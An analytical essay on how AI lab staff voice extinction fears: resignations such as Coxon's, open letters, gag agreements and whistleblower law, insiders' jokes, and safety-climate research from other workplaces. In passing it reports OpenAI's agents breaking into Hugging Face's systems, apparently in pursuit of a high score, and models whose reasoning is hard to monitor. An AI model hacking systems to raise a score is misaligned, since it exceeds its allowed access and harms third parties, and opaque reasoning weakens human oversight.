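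Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. He made no accusation against Google and said it had acted very responsibly.

News coverage tends to group these cases together. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people, including Sharma, who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026. The article acknowledges that their reasons varied but presents the departures as a single trend of safety staff leaving over ethics. Ilya Sutskever and Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team together, quit within days of each other in May 2024 but on very different terms. Leike publicly criticised the company's safety culture, while Sutskever wrote that he was "confident" OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, as Fortune (2024) reported.

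How much people lose by leaving is also easy to overestimate. Leike moved to Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in OpenAI looking careless, and Sutskever founded his own company. Anthropic's founders left their jobs for stakes that have become enormously valuable. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, presumes that researchers who had left Google over safety did so after their shares had vested, so they could keep them. This doesn't make these people insincere, but a famous researcher with savings and several job offers loses much less by resigning than a junior engineer would.

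### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry, so he had no new employer to please.

News reports disagree about when Coxon posted his resignation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, gives Monday, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives late Tuesday. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, give 9 September, a Wednesday. He posted it on X, which encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number. The number on Coxon's post corresponds to 17:04 on Tuesday 8 September in California, or 00:04 on 9 September in Universal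 Time. Monday therefore looks like a mistake, and the other two dates depend on the time zone.

Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for just four months. Some readers will have assumed he was there much longer, because Fortune's headline on Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, refers to three years at "the lab". The article itself correctly divides the three years between OpenAI and Anthropic. His description of Anthropic is therefore based on one summer there, compared with more than two years at OpenAI.

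Most newspapers quoted only part of the thread. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish article that translates it at length, includes his answer to people who ask why anyone with these beliefs would keep building. He said that Anthropic's staff, who he thought understood the stakes better than OpenAI's, expect nobody else to act responsibly and conclude that they must get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack (an office chat program). He thought that trying to speed up alignment work during a race makes sense only for someone extraordinarily confident that no better course exists.

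Coxon wrote that warning shots such as the break-in at Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a pace. He thought preventing a global race might still require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by asking researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

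Coxon did not claim that Anthropic had broken a safety rule. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that it might: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. Stanciuc points out that Coxon never called either company's safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. This is consistent with Coxon's claim that neither company acts responsibly, if he considers it irresponsible to take part in the race at all, however carefully. Even if all his testimony is accurate, it doesn't show whether Anthropic follows its own rules.

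He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Someone only pretending to be afraid could have waited two months, posted the same thread and kept some shares. The timing is therefore good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though its strength depends on how many shares he gave up and how much money he already had.

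Coxon kept his OpenAI equity, which could rise in value if investors came to see AI as immensely powerful. But he had accused OpenAI of irresponsibility in the same thread, which would be an odd way to promote the company. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, presumably his OpenAI shares. If he does, he would no longer have that financial motive.

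Neither company immediately answered reporters' requests for comment. Anthropic safety researchers Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton publicly backed parts of his account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate".

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with Leike's very similar post in 2024, which drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's, which drew about 1 million in its first two days. Leike had led the team responsible for controlling superhuman AI, so the number of views doesn't reflect how much the writer was in a position to know. Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen in 2026 because it had turned against AI companies' data centres. He adds that a true warning can spread as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of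 whether the warning is true.

### The letters of 2024 and 2026

Resignations come from one person at a time, whereas an open letter can show how many people agree.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, its thirteen signatories were eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid such criticism, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

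Only four of the eleven signatories from OpenAI still worked there, and all four withheld their names. OpenAI had more than a thousand employees at the time, so they were less than half a percent of its staff. The letter was about being afraid to speak, and people who shared that fear had the best reason not to sign, so the small number of signatures doesn't show that almost nobody agreed.

Platformer objected that the signatories called the company reckless without offering many details. Staff might leave out details because they have none or because strict confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing any, so the vagueness doesn't help much in deciding whether to believe them.

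*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, had far more signatories. It asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported more than 1,100 signatories, and Nolan more than 1,300, possibly from a later count. Nolan mentions senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among them, but the press did not break down the totals by company.

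The share of staff who signed depends heavily on who counts as staff. If the companies had 10,000 eligible employees between them, 1,300 signatures would be 13%, but if they had 30,000, it would be about 4%. For Google and Meta especially, the share would be far smaller if the whole payroll were counted rather than just the AI researchers.

Employees might leave an open letter unsigned because they disagree with it, but also because they were on holiday, disliked one sentence or feared their boss. Suppose half of a lab's 2,000 employees agree with a letter. If 60% of those hear of it in time, and a third of that group are willing to sign, the letter gets 200 signatures. An observer who counted every missing signature as disagreement would put support at 10% when it was 50%.

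Signing may also have taken less courage than it seems. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter, so an engineer at either company who signed it was agreeing with some of the company's most powerful people. The number of signatures is therefore a better guide to opinion, because fear kept fewer people from signing. But the letter was about pace, so someone worried about job losses or cyberattacks could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone.

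Within days of the board removing Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They had money at stake, since a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company surviving, and they could see their colleagues signing. Seven months later, four employees signed a letter about risk, all anonymously. Perhaps few staff were worried, but the first letter was also much safer to sign, so the difference in numbers doesn't show how many were.

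### The people who stay and speak

Some employees voice their fears without resigning. Several do so in *From Inside*, a Palisade Research video series that launched in late September 2026 with 12 of its 22 recorded interviews. Palisade recruited interviewees through its own contacts. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon, according to SMARTmania, so the interviewers had a position of their own.

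The participants described their workplaces as well as their fears. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report on the project published in The Jerusalem Post, says that participants thought labs celebrated people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, described labs "racing each other, kind of blindfolded". Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said the organisation had become more siloed and that it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction. Testimony like hers is more useful because others who worked there at the time could confirm or dispute it.

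Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes a Google DeepMind research scientist in the series, who said that he would leave if he didn't believe his work was directly reducing the risk, and that the companies won't stop building these systems because he leaves. He is probably right about the effect of one resignation, but Coxon's closing appeal was aimed at researchers who each reason this way. Jeffrey Ladish drew the opposite conclusion and left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

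According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving thinks the labs exaggerate how much their problem is one of coordination, and that a lab could stop on its own. Irving now runs research at a nonprofit, so he can say this at less risk to his career than a current lab employee could.

### What keeps staff quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

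After Vox published the terms, Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat to vested shares, that he was embarrassed by it and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company dropped the clause, released most former employees from their promises and let Kokotajlo keep his equity. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they had no complaints. Outsiders couldn't have known to discount this silence at the time, because the agreements were secret.

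Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, and companies have good reasons for them, since a rival could copy a leaked design. But staff may need to discuss unreleased systems with outside experts to assess the danger. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that there was also a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish.

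In the most recent dispute, OpenAI fired Wang, Korbak and Balesni. The company says they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation and broke company rules on handling sensitive material. Landymore (2026), in *Sacked OpenAI Insiders Say the Company Is Firing Anyone Who Warns*, reports that the three deny this. They also deny leaking to The Information, which had reported that OpenAI's latest models use a design that makes their reasoning hard for people to monitor. In an open letter, they wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI".

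Whether OpenAI treated them fairly depends on what its rules allowed and whether it had tolerated similar conversations before. Either way, colleagues who aren't sure which conversations are allowed will probably avoid them all, including some that OpenAI would want them to have.

Staff still have financial reasons not to criticise their employers, even without the old terms. Employees whose shares vest over several years lose the unvested ones if they leave, and shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation. Foreign staff on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled employees, also normally have only up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. The field is also small. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an applicant to Anthropic asked for anonymity even to discuss an interview question, for fear of hurting future job opportunities.

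Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected whistleblowers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

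California's act would probably have done little to protect Coxon. A pretraining researcher may not count as a covered employee, and posting on X is not a report to any of the listed recipients. Talking to an outside safety organisation, as OpenAI says its three researchers did, does not count either.

Anthropic's listing gives its staff a further protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud. A researcher who discovered a false safety claim in the prospectus would therefore be better protected than one who thought an honestly described plan was reckless. Most of the complaints staff have made in public are of the second kind, about haste and poor judgement, which are usually legal. *Right to Warn* made the same point in 2024 when it criticised whistleblower protections for focusing on illegal activity.

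Better evidence about these barriers may be coming. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), founded by Karl Koch, has consulted more than 100 governance researchers and surveyed lab employees about what stops them from speaking, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. AIWI invites staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take a survey and promises not to compare or rank the companies. Staff therefore have one less reason to flatter or punish their employer, but outsiders won't learn from the results which lab's employees are most afraid to speak.

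### Bad culture, or one that lets people object?

OpenAI's history is the best case for treating departures as a sign of bad culture. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months up to August 2024. Temperament or a quarrel with a manager may explain one resignation, but these explanations are less plausible when half of a group leaves. OpenAI also dissolved the Superalignment team days after its leaders quit, and moved its members to other groups. If the company had valued the team's work and only disliked its leaders, it could have appointed new ones.

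The complaints have been fairly consistent. Leike in 2024 and Robinson in 2026 both described OpenAI as being in a hurry to launch products, although they had done different jobs there. Leike's account may have influenced Robinson's, since it was well known at OpenAI, but Robinson was describing what he had seen himself two years later.

The number of employees who resign over extinction risk depends partly on how many worried people a company hires, and a company that hires none will have no such resignations. If one lab has 200 worried employees and 10% resign in a year, it has 20 resignations. If another has 10 worried employees and half resign, it has only 5, although each was five times as likely to leave. A reader who counted headlines would wrongly conclude that the first lab was worse.

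Hiring could distort the comparison further. According to Axios, Anthropic asks candidates about putting its mission ahead of the future share price, and Amodei has questioned whether newer employees join for the right reasons. Candidates can easily guess the answer the interviewer wants. But if the question does help select people who put the mission first, Anthropic's staff will be more willing than most to give up money on principle, so less misconduct would lead one of them to resign.

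Public criticism from people who keep their jobs is also some evidence that a company tolerates dissent. Hubinger backed Coxon's warning under his own name while leading a safety team at Anthropic. OpenAI's firing of the three researchers suggests it is less tolerant, but the cases aren't quite comparable, because Hubinger gave an opinion and OpenAI accuses the three of sharing confidential information.

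A company's response to an objection is more informative than the objection itself. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that internal protests and public resignations can change a lab's behaviour, because companies fear that staff will see them as "the bad guys" and that hiring will suffer. OpenAI backed down on its non-disparagement terms within days of their becoming public, which supports his argument. But Turner left after his petition and 25-page alternative failed to win the binding limits he wanted.

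Neither case shows how often staff objections succeed, because those that succeed quietly rarely reach the news. A lab could help answer this by publishing how many people leave its safety and capabilities teams each year, and how many of them had first raised a safety concern with a manager. If worried staff left no faster than their colleagues, the publicized resignations would be hard to blame on the lab's culture.

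## Informal talk inside the companies

Most lab employees never resign in public or sign an open letter. Outsiders mostly hear from them through jokes, posts on X, leaked office messages and remarks to reporters. This casual talk comes from a wider range of staff than resignations do, but the listener usually has to guess what the speaker meant.

### The "Lol" replies

In September 2026, the BBC reported that anonymous insiders had answered extinction warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". They seem to have been replying to a reporter, not chatting with colleagues, and the BBC chose which words to print from its conversations with several people. The replies therefore show that some insiders laugh at the warnings, but they don't show how many do.

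The simplest explanation is that they don't believe the warnings. According to Mesazhi, they argued that claims about extinction often rest on very hypothetical scenarios without concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon when they both worked there thought his new fear was exaggerated for the same reason. Coxon concedes part of this. Gulf News quotes him as saying he needs to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, and that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

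Rishub Jain, the former DeepMind employee who partly attributed the laughter to long familiarity, founded a safety research company in summer 2026. He told the BBC that AI company staff hadn't suddenly become afraid the previous week that AI would kill everyone. On his account, they were laughing at how late the public alarm was, but this is an informed guess, since he was explaining other people's laughter. Jain takes other dangers seriously, including users and hackers getting around a model's safeguards.

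Some insiders may dislike the people who give the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking". He also said these arguments helped frontier labs recruit certain types of people. He clearly rejects both the arguments and the people who make them, but others may reject only the people. Some respondents to Severin Field's survey, for instance, took catastrophic risks seriously but thought people overstate them.

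The laughter could also be a way of coping with fear, as dark humour is for some nurses and paramedics. No one in the BBC's report gave this explanation, but few people would tell a reporter they joke because they are scared.

A joke from Hugging Face shows that joking about a risk isn't, by itself, evidence of disbelief. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, the company briefly posted a document telling AI agents that there was no need to hack Hugging Face and that they should get their high score somewhere else. Its staff knew that AI agents could break in, because some just had.

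Disbelief is still the best-supported explanation for the BBC's group, since its members gave reasons for it. There is no comparable evidence about what other staff mean when they laugh.

### Hubinger's exclamation mark

Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon's thread sounded oddly cheerful. "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote on X, as quoted by Stanciuc. No reporter edited his words. Lab staff usually need permission to give an interview, and a communications department may insist on editing a podcast, so a post on X can be closer to how someone normally talks.

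Axios reports that people widely saw the post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares. Fear marketing seems less likely. Hubinger also wrote in the post that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one, which a marketing department trying to make AI sound powerful could have left out. Companies preparing to sell shares also tend to discourage dramatic public statements by staff, because securities law limits what they can say before the sale. Axios described the labs as "in full panic" about public hostility to AI even before the Anthropic posts, so they had little reason to want another scare.

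The post may have reached people Hubinger wasn't thinking about. Other AI researchers would read "we really do earnestly believe" as a reply to the familiar accusation that they are making it up, and the exclamation mark as emphasis. To someone who had never heard the argument, he seemed cheerful about the death of everyone they knew. He soon added that he considered the risk from present models low (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*), which suggests that he hadn't written the first post with a general audience in mind.

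Hubinger didn't say who "we" were. His colleague Samuel Marks was more careful about whom he spoke for. The start of his post, reproduced in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), says he was writing "in a personal capacity" and not for Anthropic. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and claimed that concern rises with seniority. Like Hubinger, he described his colleagues' beliefs without saying how many held them.

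Staff at other labs also discuss serious matters casually. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that if the world could coordinate a slowdown in AI capabilities, "I would likely press that magic button." The podcaster Liron Shapira treated this as momentum towards a slowdown, though he acknowledged that, as far as he knew, Roon was not one of OpenAI's senior leaders. Roon was using a flippant-sounding phrase to endorse a drastic policy, on the condition that everyone else slowed down too.

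### p(doom) as shop talk

The term p(doom) began as an inside joke among AI researchers. It borrows the notation for probability, P(A), with "doom" meaning the end of the world. Asking for someone's p(doom) later became a way to start a conversation. If one colleague answers "2%" and another answers "50%", each learns roughly how likely the other thinks doom is, but probably doesn't assume the other calculated the number.

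Axios calls this way of talking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. Lab staff may say 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty. But for a drug or a plane, a 10% chance of death would normally be based on trials or failure records, and a regulator would act on it. People outside the labs reasonably expect the same of any number about death, so they take the 10% as a warning.

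They are right to ask why the labs continue, because deep uncertainty makes the number less precise but doesn't make the danger smaller.

The numbers also change as people repeat them. Hubinger's estimate was more than 10% within the next decade, which runs to 2036. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gave it as more than 10% by the next football World Cup, less than four years away. The columnist had probably combined it with Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% by the World Cup. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, kept the ten years but dropped "more than".

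In an Irish Times interview, the philosopher Carissa Véliz said that predictions of AI catastrophe vary widely because nobody knows. She compared a forecast by nine experts, who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, with one by a group of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts, who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The first figure is about 80 times the second, though it covers an extra century and a broader outcome. Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably nearer the truth. She also wonders whether everyone who makes these predictions believes them, since some may be partly marketing.

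### Private fears and public words

Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Tech companies do pay people to make them sound good. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who helped Google DeepMind with its public messaging after ChatGPT came out, says in TIME's *He Did PR for Zuckerberg, Musk and Google* that he "only told half the story". But he left to start a career in reining in the industry, and the half he didn't tell may not have been about extinction.

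A few private remarks have become public, so outsiders can compare them with what the same people or companies were saying openly.

| Remark | Speaker and audience | How it became public | Who selected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than Google should develop AI first (2015) | Sam Altman, emailing Elon Musk | Filing in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, 2024 | Musk's lawyers |
| OpenAI should become less open as it gets closer to building AI (2016) | Ilya Sutskever, emailing Musk and other founders | OpenAI's website, 2024 | OpenAI |
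| OpenAI will build a bunker before releasing AGI (2023) | Sutskever, to OpenAI researchers | Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) | A researcher who was present, then Hao |
| It is hard to run a business from which no bad person ever benefits (2025) | Dario Amodei, to Anthropic's staff on Slack | WIRED | Whoever leaked it, then WIRED |

Altman's email gives Coxon's claim only limited support. He told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". He had already called superhuman AI a grave threat on his public blog that year, so he wasn't hiding his alarm. The email reveals more about his wish to get ahead of Google. Altman also wanted the support of Musk, who feared both AI and Google's DeepMind, so he may have tailored even this private message to its reader.

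Sutskever's email shows a clearer gap between public and private statements. OpenAI had just launched with a promise to encourage its researchers to publish their work. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for a while, partly because it helped with recruitment, but that the company needn't always share its science. One of his reasons was that an unscrupulous group could use it to build an unsafe AI. So the founders were less committed to openness than they sounded, partly out of concern for safety. OpenAI published this email to answer Musk's accusation that it had betrayed its mission, and had no reason to publish emails that supported his case.

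Hao's account leaves unclear how serious Sutskever was about the bunker. When a puzzled researcher asked what he meant, he reportedly added that going into it would be optional. That could have been a deadpan joke or a sincere answer about a real plan. Other people at OpenAI told Hao that he often mentioned the bunker, so he probably didn't make it up on the spot. Hao and Charlie Warzel had earlier reported in the *Atlantic* (2023) that Sutskever led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI" and burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that didn't do what people wanted. The chant became a Slack emoji, which employees could have used to express awe, tease Sutskever or just agree with a message.

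Kevin Roose described the mood at Anthropic in *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism*, a *New York Times* article from July 2023. One employee often had trouble sleeping because he worried about AI. Another estimated over lunch that there was a 20% chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within ten years. Both knew they were talking to a reporter, whom Anthropic had let in shortly before it released a new model. Their remarks therefore show how openly Anthropic's staff discussed their fears in 2023, but not whether they were more frightened in private.

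Private views can also differ from the public debate in unexpected ways. Jasmine Sun is a writer who spends a lot of time with people who build AI. In her 80,000 Hours interview, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, the host mentions her observation that most people she knows in the field think the median person is "screwed". The host took many of them to mean disruption such as job losses, and some to mean extinction. Sun also describes a man at a conference workshop who worried less about what would happen to people after AGI than that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the labs, but someone who holds it could sound relaxed about human extinction while believing it quite likely.

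*Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by a former employee, never quotes anyone's private words without permission, and warns that readers can't verify its descriptions of private conversations. This protects colleagues, but as with Coxon's claim, readers have to trust one former employee.

Contracts can also widen the gap between what staff say privately and what they say publicly. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some of DeepMind's British staff have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. Dozens joined a discussion of the clause on an internal messaging platform, where some objected by posting an emoji that read "1984". One of two current employees interviewed by the *Washington Post* doubted that Google could enforce the clause but thought it would intimidate people anyway.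 Google told staff on 30 October 2026 that it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and it has removed the lifetime ban for new hires.

Coxon's claim is plausible, but none of these messages proves it. A better test would compare what the same executive said about extinction in public and in private during the same month. The court emails don't allow this comparison for recent years, because OpenAI's staff hardly use email. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, recalled receiving about ten emails in his time there, because staff used Slack for everything.

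### What insiders think their colleagues believe

There is no poll, but several insiders have described what their colleagues think. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that only a minority of employees would give reducing existential risk as their main reason for joining, and that considerably more would mention reducing some kind of risk, or the other principles in the company's charter. He called these strong impressions, not survey data. Reasons for joining also aren't the same as beliefs, since someone can take a job for the research and still think AI might kill everyone. Hilton noted that some colleagues had come to care about existential risk only after they joined.

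French-Owen later wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that he thought safety mattered more at the company than its critics assumed, but that most of the safety work dealt with practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, rather than an intelligence explosion or power-seeking AI. This partly describes how people spent their time, which doesn't establish their motives. An engineer may block requests for help with a pathogen because it could kill millions, or because the work was assigned.

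The company also changed quickly between these two accounts. French-Owen says it grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there. Even if nobody left, about two-thirds of its staff had arrived within that year, long after Hilton's account. Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher, thinks fast hiring splintered the company's culture. If so, there may no longer be a typical view of extinction at OpenAI, and a new employee on a product team could honestly describe a different company from the one a long-serving safety researcher knows.

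Fast hiring could also help explain Marks's claim about seniority. In a company that has grown quickly, many senior people are also early employees, who joined when people outside the field took less interest in AI. They may worry more because worried people founded the company, rather than because promotion gave them access to alarming information. Comparing junior and senior staff who joined in the same year could separate these explanations. If the senior staff were still more worried, what they had learned on the job would be a likelier cause, though the company might also promote people who share its founders' fears.

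### One joke, four possible speakers

Suppose a capabilities engineer reads Coxon's post and writes in her team's chat, "Great, I can stop paying into my pension." She might think talk of extinction is nonsense. She might have heard the warning so often that it bores her, whatever she thinks of the risk. She might be frightened and trying to lighten the mood, or she might take the danger seriously but find Coxon self-important.

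The joke fits all four explanations, so an outsider needs to know more about her. If she treats Hubinger's post with respect and makes fun only of Coxon, the joke probably comes from dislike of Coxon. If she has actually stopped paying into her pension, she is more likely to be frightened, unless she needs the money for rent. The audience matters too. She may want to talk about the subject if she tells the joke to close friends, but she may be trying to fit in if she tells it in front of a manager who hates doomers.

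Two such facts can greatly change how likely the four explanations are. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the explanations are equally likely once she has told the joke. We then learn that she told the same joke in 2024, before anyone had heard of Coxon, and that she put the risk of extinction at 10% or more in an anonymous survey.

| Explanation | Chance she would have told it in 2024 | Chance she would give 10% or more | Probability after the first fact | Probability after both |
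|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | 40% | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Long familiarity | 80% | 40% | 40% | 38% |
| Coping | 60% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Dislike of Coxon | 20% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

After the first fact, each explanation's probability is its share of the second column's total, so coping gets 60 out of 200, or 30%. The last column comes from multiplying these probabilities by the third column and taking shares again. Familiarity is the most likely explanation after the first fact, but coping overtakes it after the second, and disbelief almost disappears. An outsider who had heard only the joke might easily have guessed disbelief first.

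A reporter who gets a "Lol" from a lab employee could learn much of this by asking how likely the employee thinks extinction is and how long they have been laughing about it.

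## Research on talk and safety in other workplaces

Nobody has tested whether AI labs whose staff talk gravely about extinction behave more carefully than labs whose staff joke about it. Psychologists have studied similar questions for more than forty years in factories, building sites and hospitals, where they can count injuries. In some of their experiments, safety improved after supervisors learned how often they discussed safety with workers. There is much less evidence on whether a solemn or flippant tone about danger affects safety.

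### How researchers measure safety climate

The Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980, with a 40-item questionnaire for workers at 20 industrial companies. *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan’s Hospitals* lists the questionnaire's eight topics. Several concerned management, such as its attitude to safety and the standing of its safety officer. Others concerned consequences for workers, such as whether working safely affected their chances of promotion or their reputation among colleagues. Workers at the same company tended to give similar answers, and inspectors judged safety programmes more effective at companies with higher scores.

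Workers learn little about priorities from official policy, because nearly every company says it puts safety first. Zohar and Polachek (2014) argue in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* that workers mainly watch what happens when safety would slow production or cost money. If a supervisor keeps choosing speed, workers conclude that speed comes first. Researchers could study this at an AI lab by surveying staff on whether their manager would delay a launch to finish a safety test.

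A survey of p(doom) wouldn't measure safety climate, because a p(doom) describes the technology more than the employer. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), four specialists checked the questions in 29 safety-climate questionnaires and marked those that didn't belong. Half of the questionnaires with misplaced questions asked how dangerous the job was. Firefighting and offshore drilling are dangerous however well the employer behaves, so answers to such questions describe the work more than the company.

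### Does climate predict injuries?

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.14 between individual workers' views of the safety climate and accidents or injuries, and −0.39 for whole groups of workers. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which injuries fell as the climate improved.

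If climate scores and injury rates both roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.39 means that about 37% of groups with a better-than-median climate would have more injuries than the median group, compared with 63% of groups with a worse-than-median climate. For individuals, at −0.14, the figures would be about 46% and 54%. So a group's shared view is a much better guide to injuries than one worker's opinion, partly because luck has so much influence on whether a particular person gets hurt.

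Climate had a stronger relationship with behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment and reporting hazards, with correlations of 0.49 for individuals and 0.51 for groups. But in the individual studies, 92% of the measures of behaviour and accidents came from the workers themselves, and someone who likes her employer may rate both its safety and her own conduct generously. The group results are more trustworthy, because 64% of their measures came from records or outside observers. When Christian and colleagues included only group injuries from medical or official records, the correlation between climate and injuries was −0.42, so workers' own reports of injuries can't explain that relationship.

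The link appears in more than one industry. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) combined 203 samples covering more than 186,000 people. The job demands that mattered most varied by industry, but in every industry studied, the most variation was explained by a supportive environment, which is a broader category than safety climate. That is some reason to expect the workplace to matter in AI research too.

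None of these correlations establishes that a good climate prevents injuries. Many researchers compared workers' views of the climate with injuries that had already happened, and a worker who has recently seen a colleague get hurt will probably think less of the company's safety. Beus and colleagues therefore separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. Earlier injuries correlated at −0.29 with a group's later view of the climate, while that view correlated at −0.24 with later injuries. The difference is small, and these figures come from only ten and eleven studies, so the safest reading is that injuries and climate predict each other about equally well.

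Even the studies that counted injuries afterwards can mislead. Old, badly guarded machines might injure people at a plant this year, workers might then give the plant a low score, and the machines might injure more people next year. The low score would predict the later injuries without helping to cause them.

Injury records are also flawed. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear punishment. A company where employees feel safe reporting injuries could therefore look more dangerous than one where they hide them. The same problem would arise if outsiders ranked AI labs by the number of incidents they disclose.

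Workers' belief that management was committed to safety predicted injuries better than the amount of safety communication did. In ten studies, groups that believed this had fewer injuries later (a correlation of −0.30). In four studies of safety communication, groups with more communication had slightly more injuries (+0.19). With only 96 groups in total, this could easily be chance, or dangerous workplaces may need more safety talk. Either way, a lot of talk about danger is poor evidence that a workplace is safe. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a 2025 study, found a strong relationship between safety climate and safety performance, but called for more research to establish which causes which.

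### Experiments with supervisors

An experiment can separate cause from effect by changing how some supervisors talk but not others. *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes such an experiment. Researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about recent conversations with their supervisors. Each week, the supervisors learned how often those conversations had concerned safety. The supervisors' managers got the same figures and used them to stress that safety was a priority.

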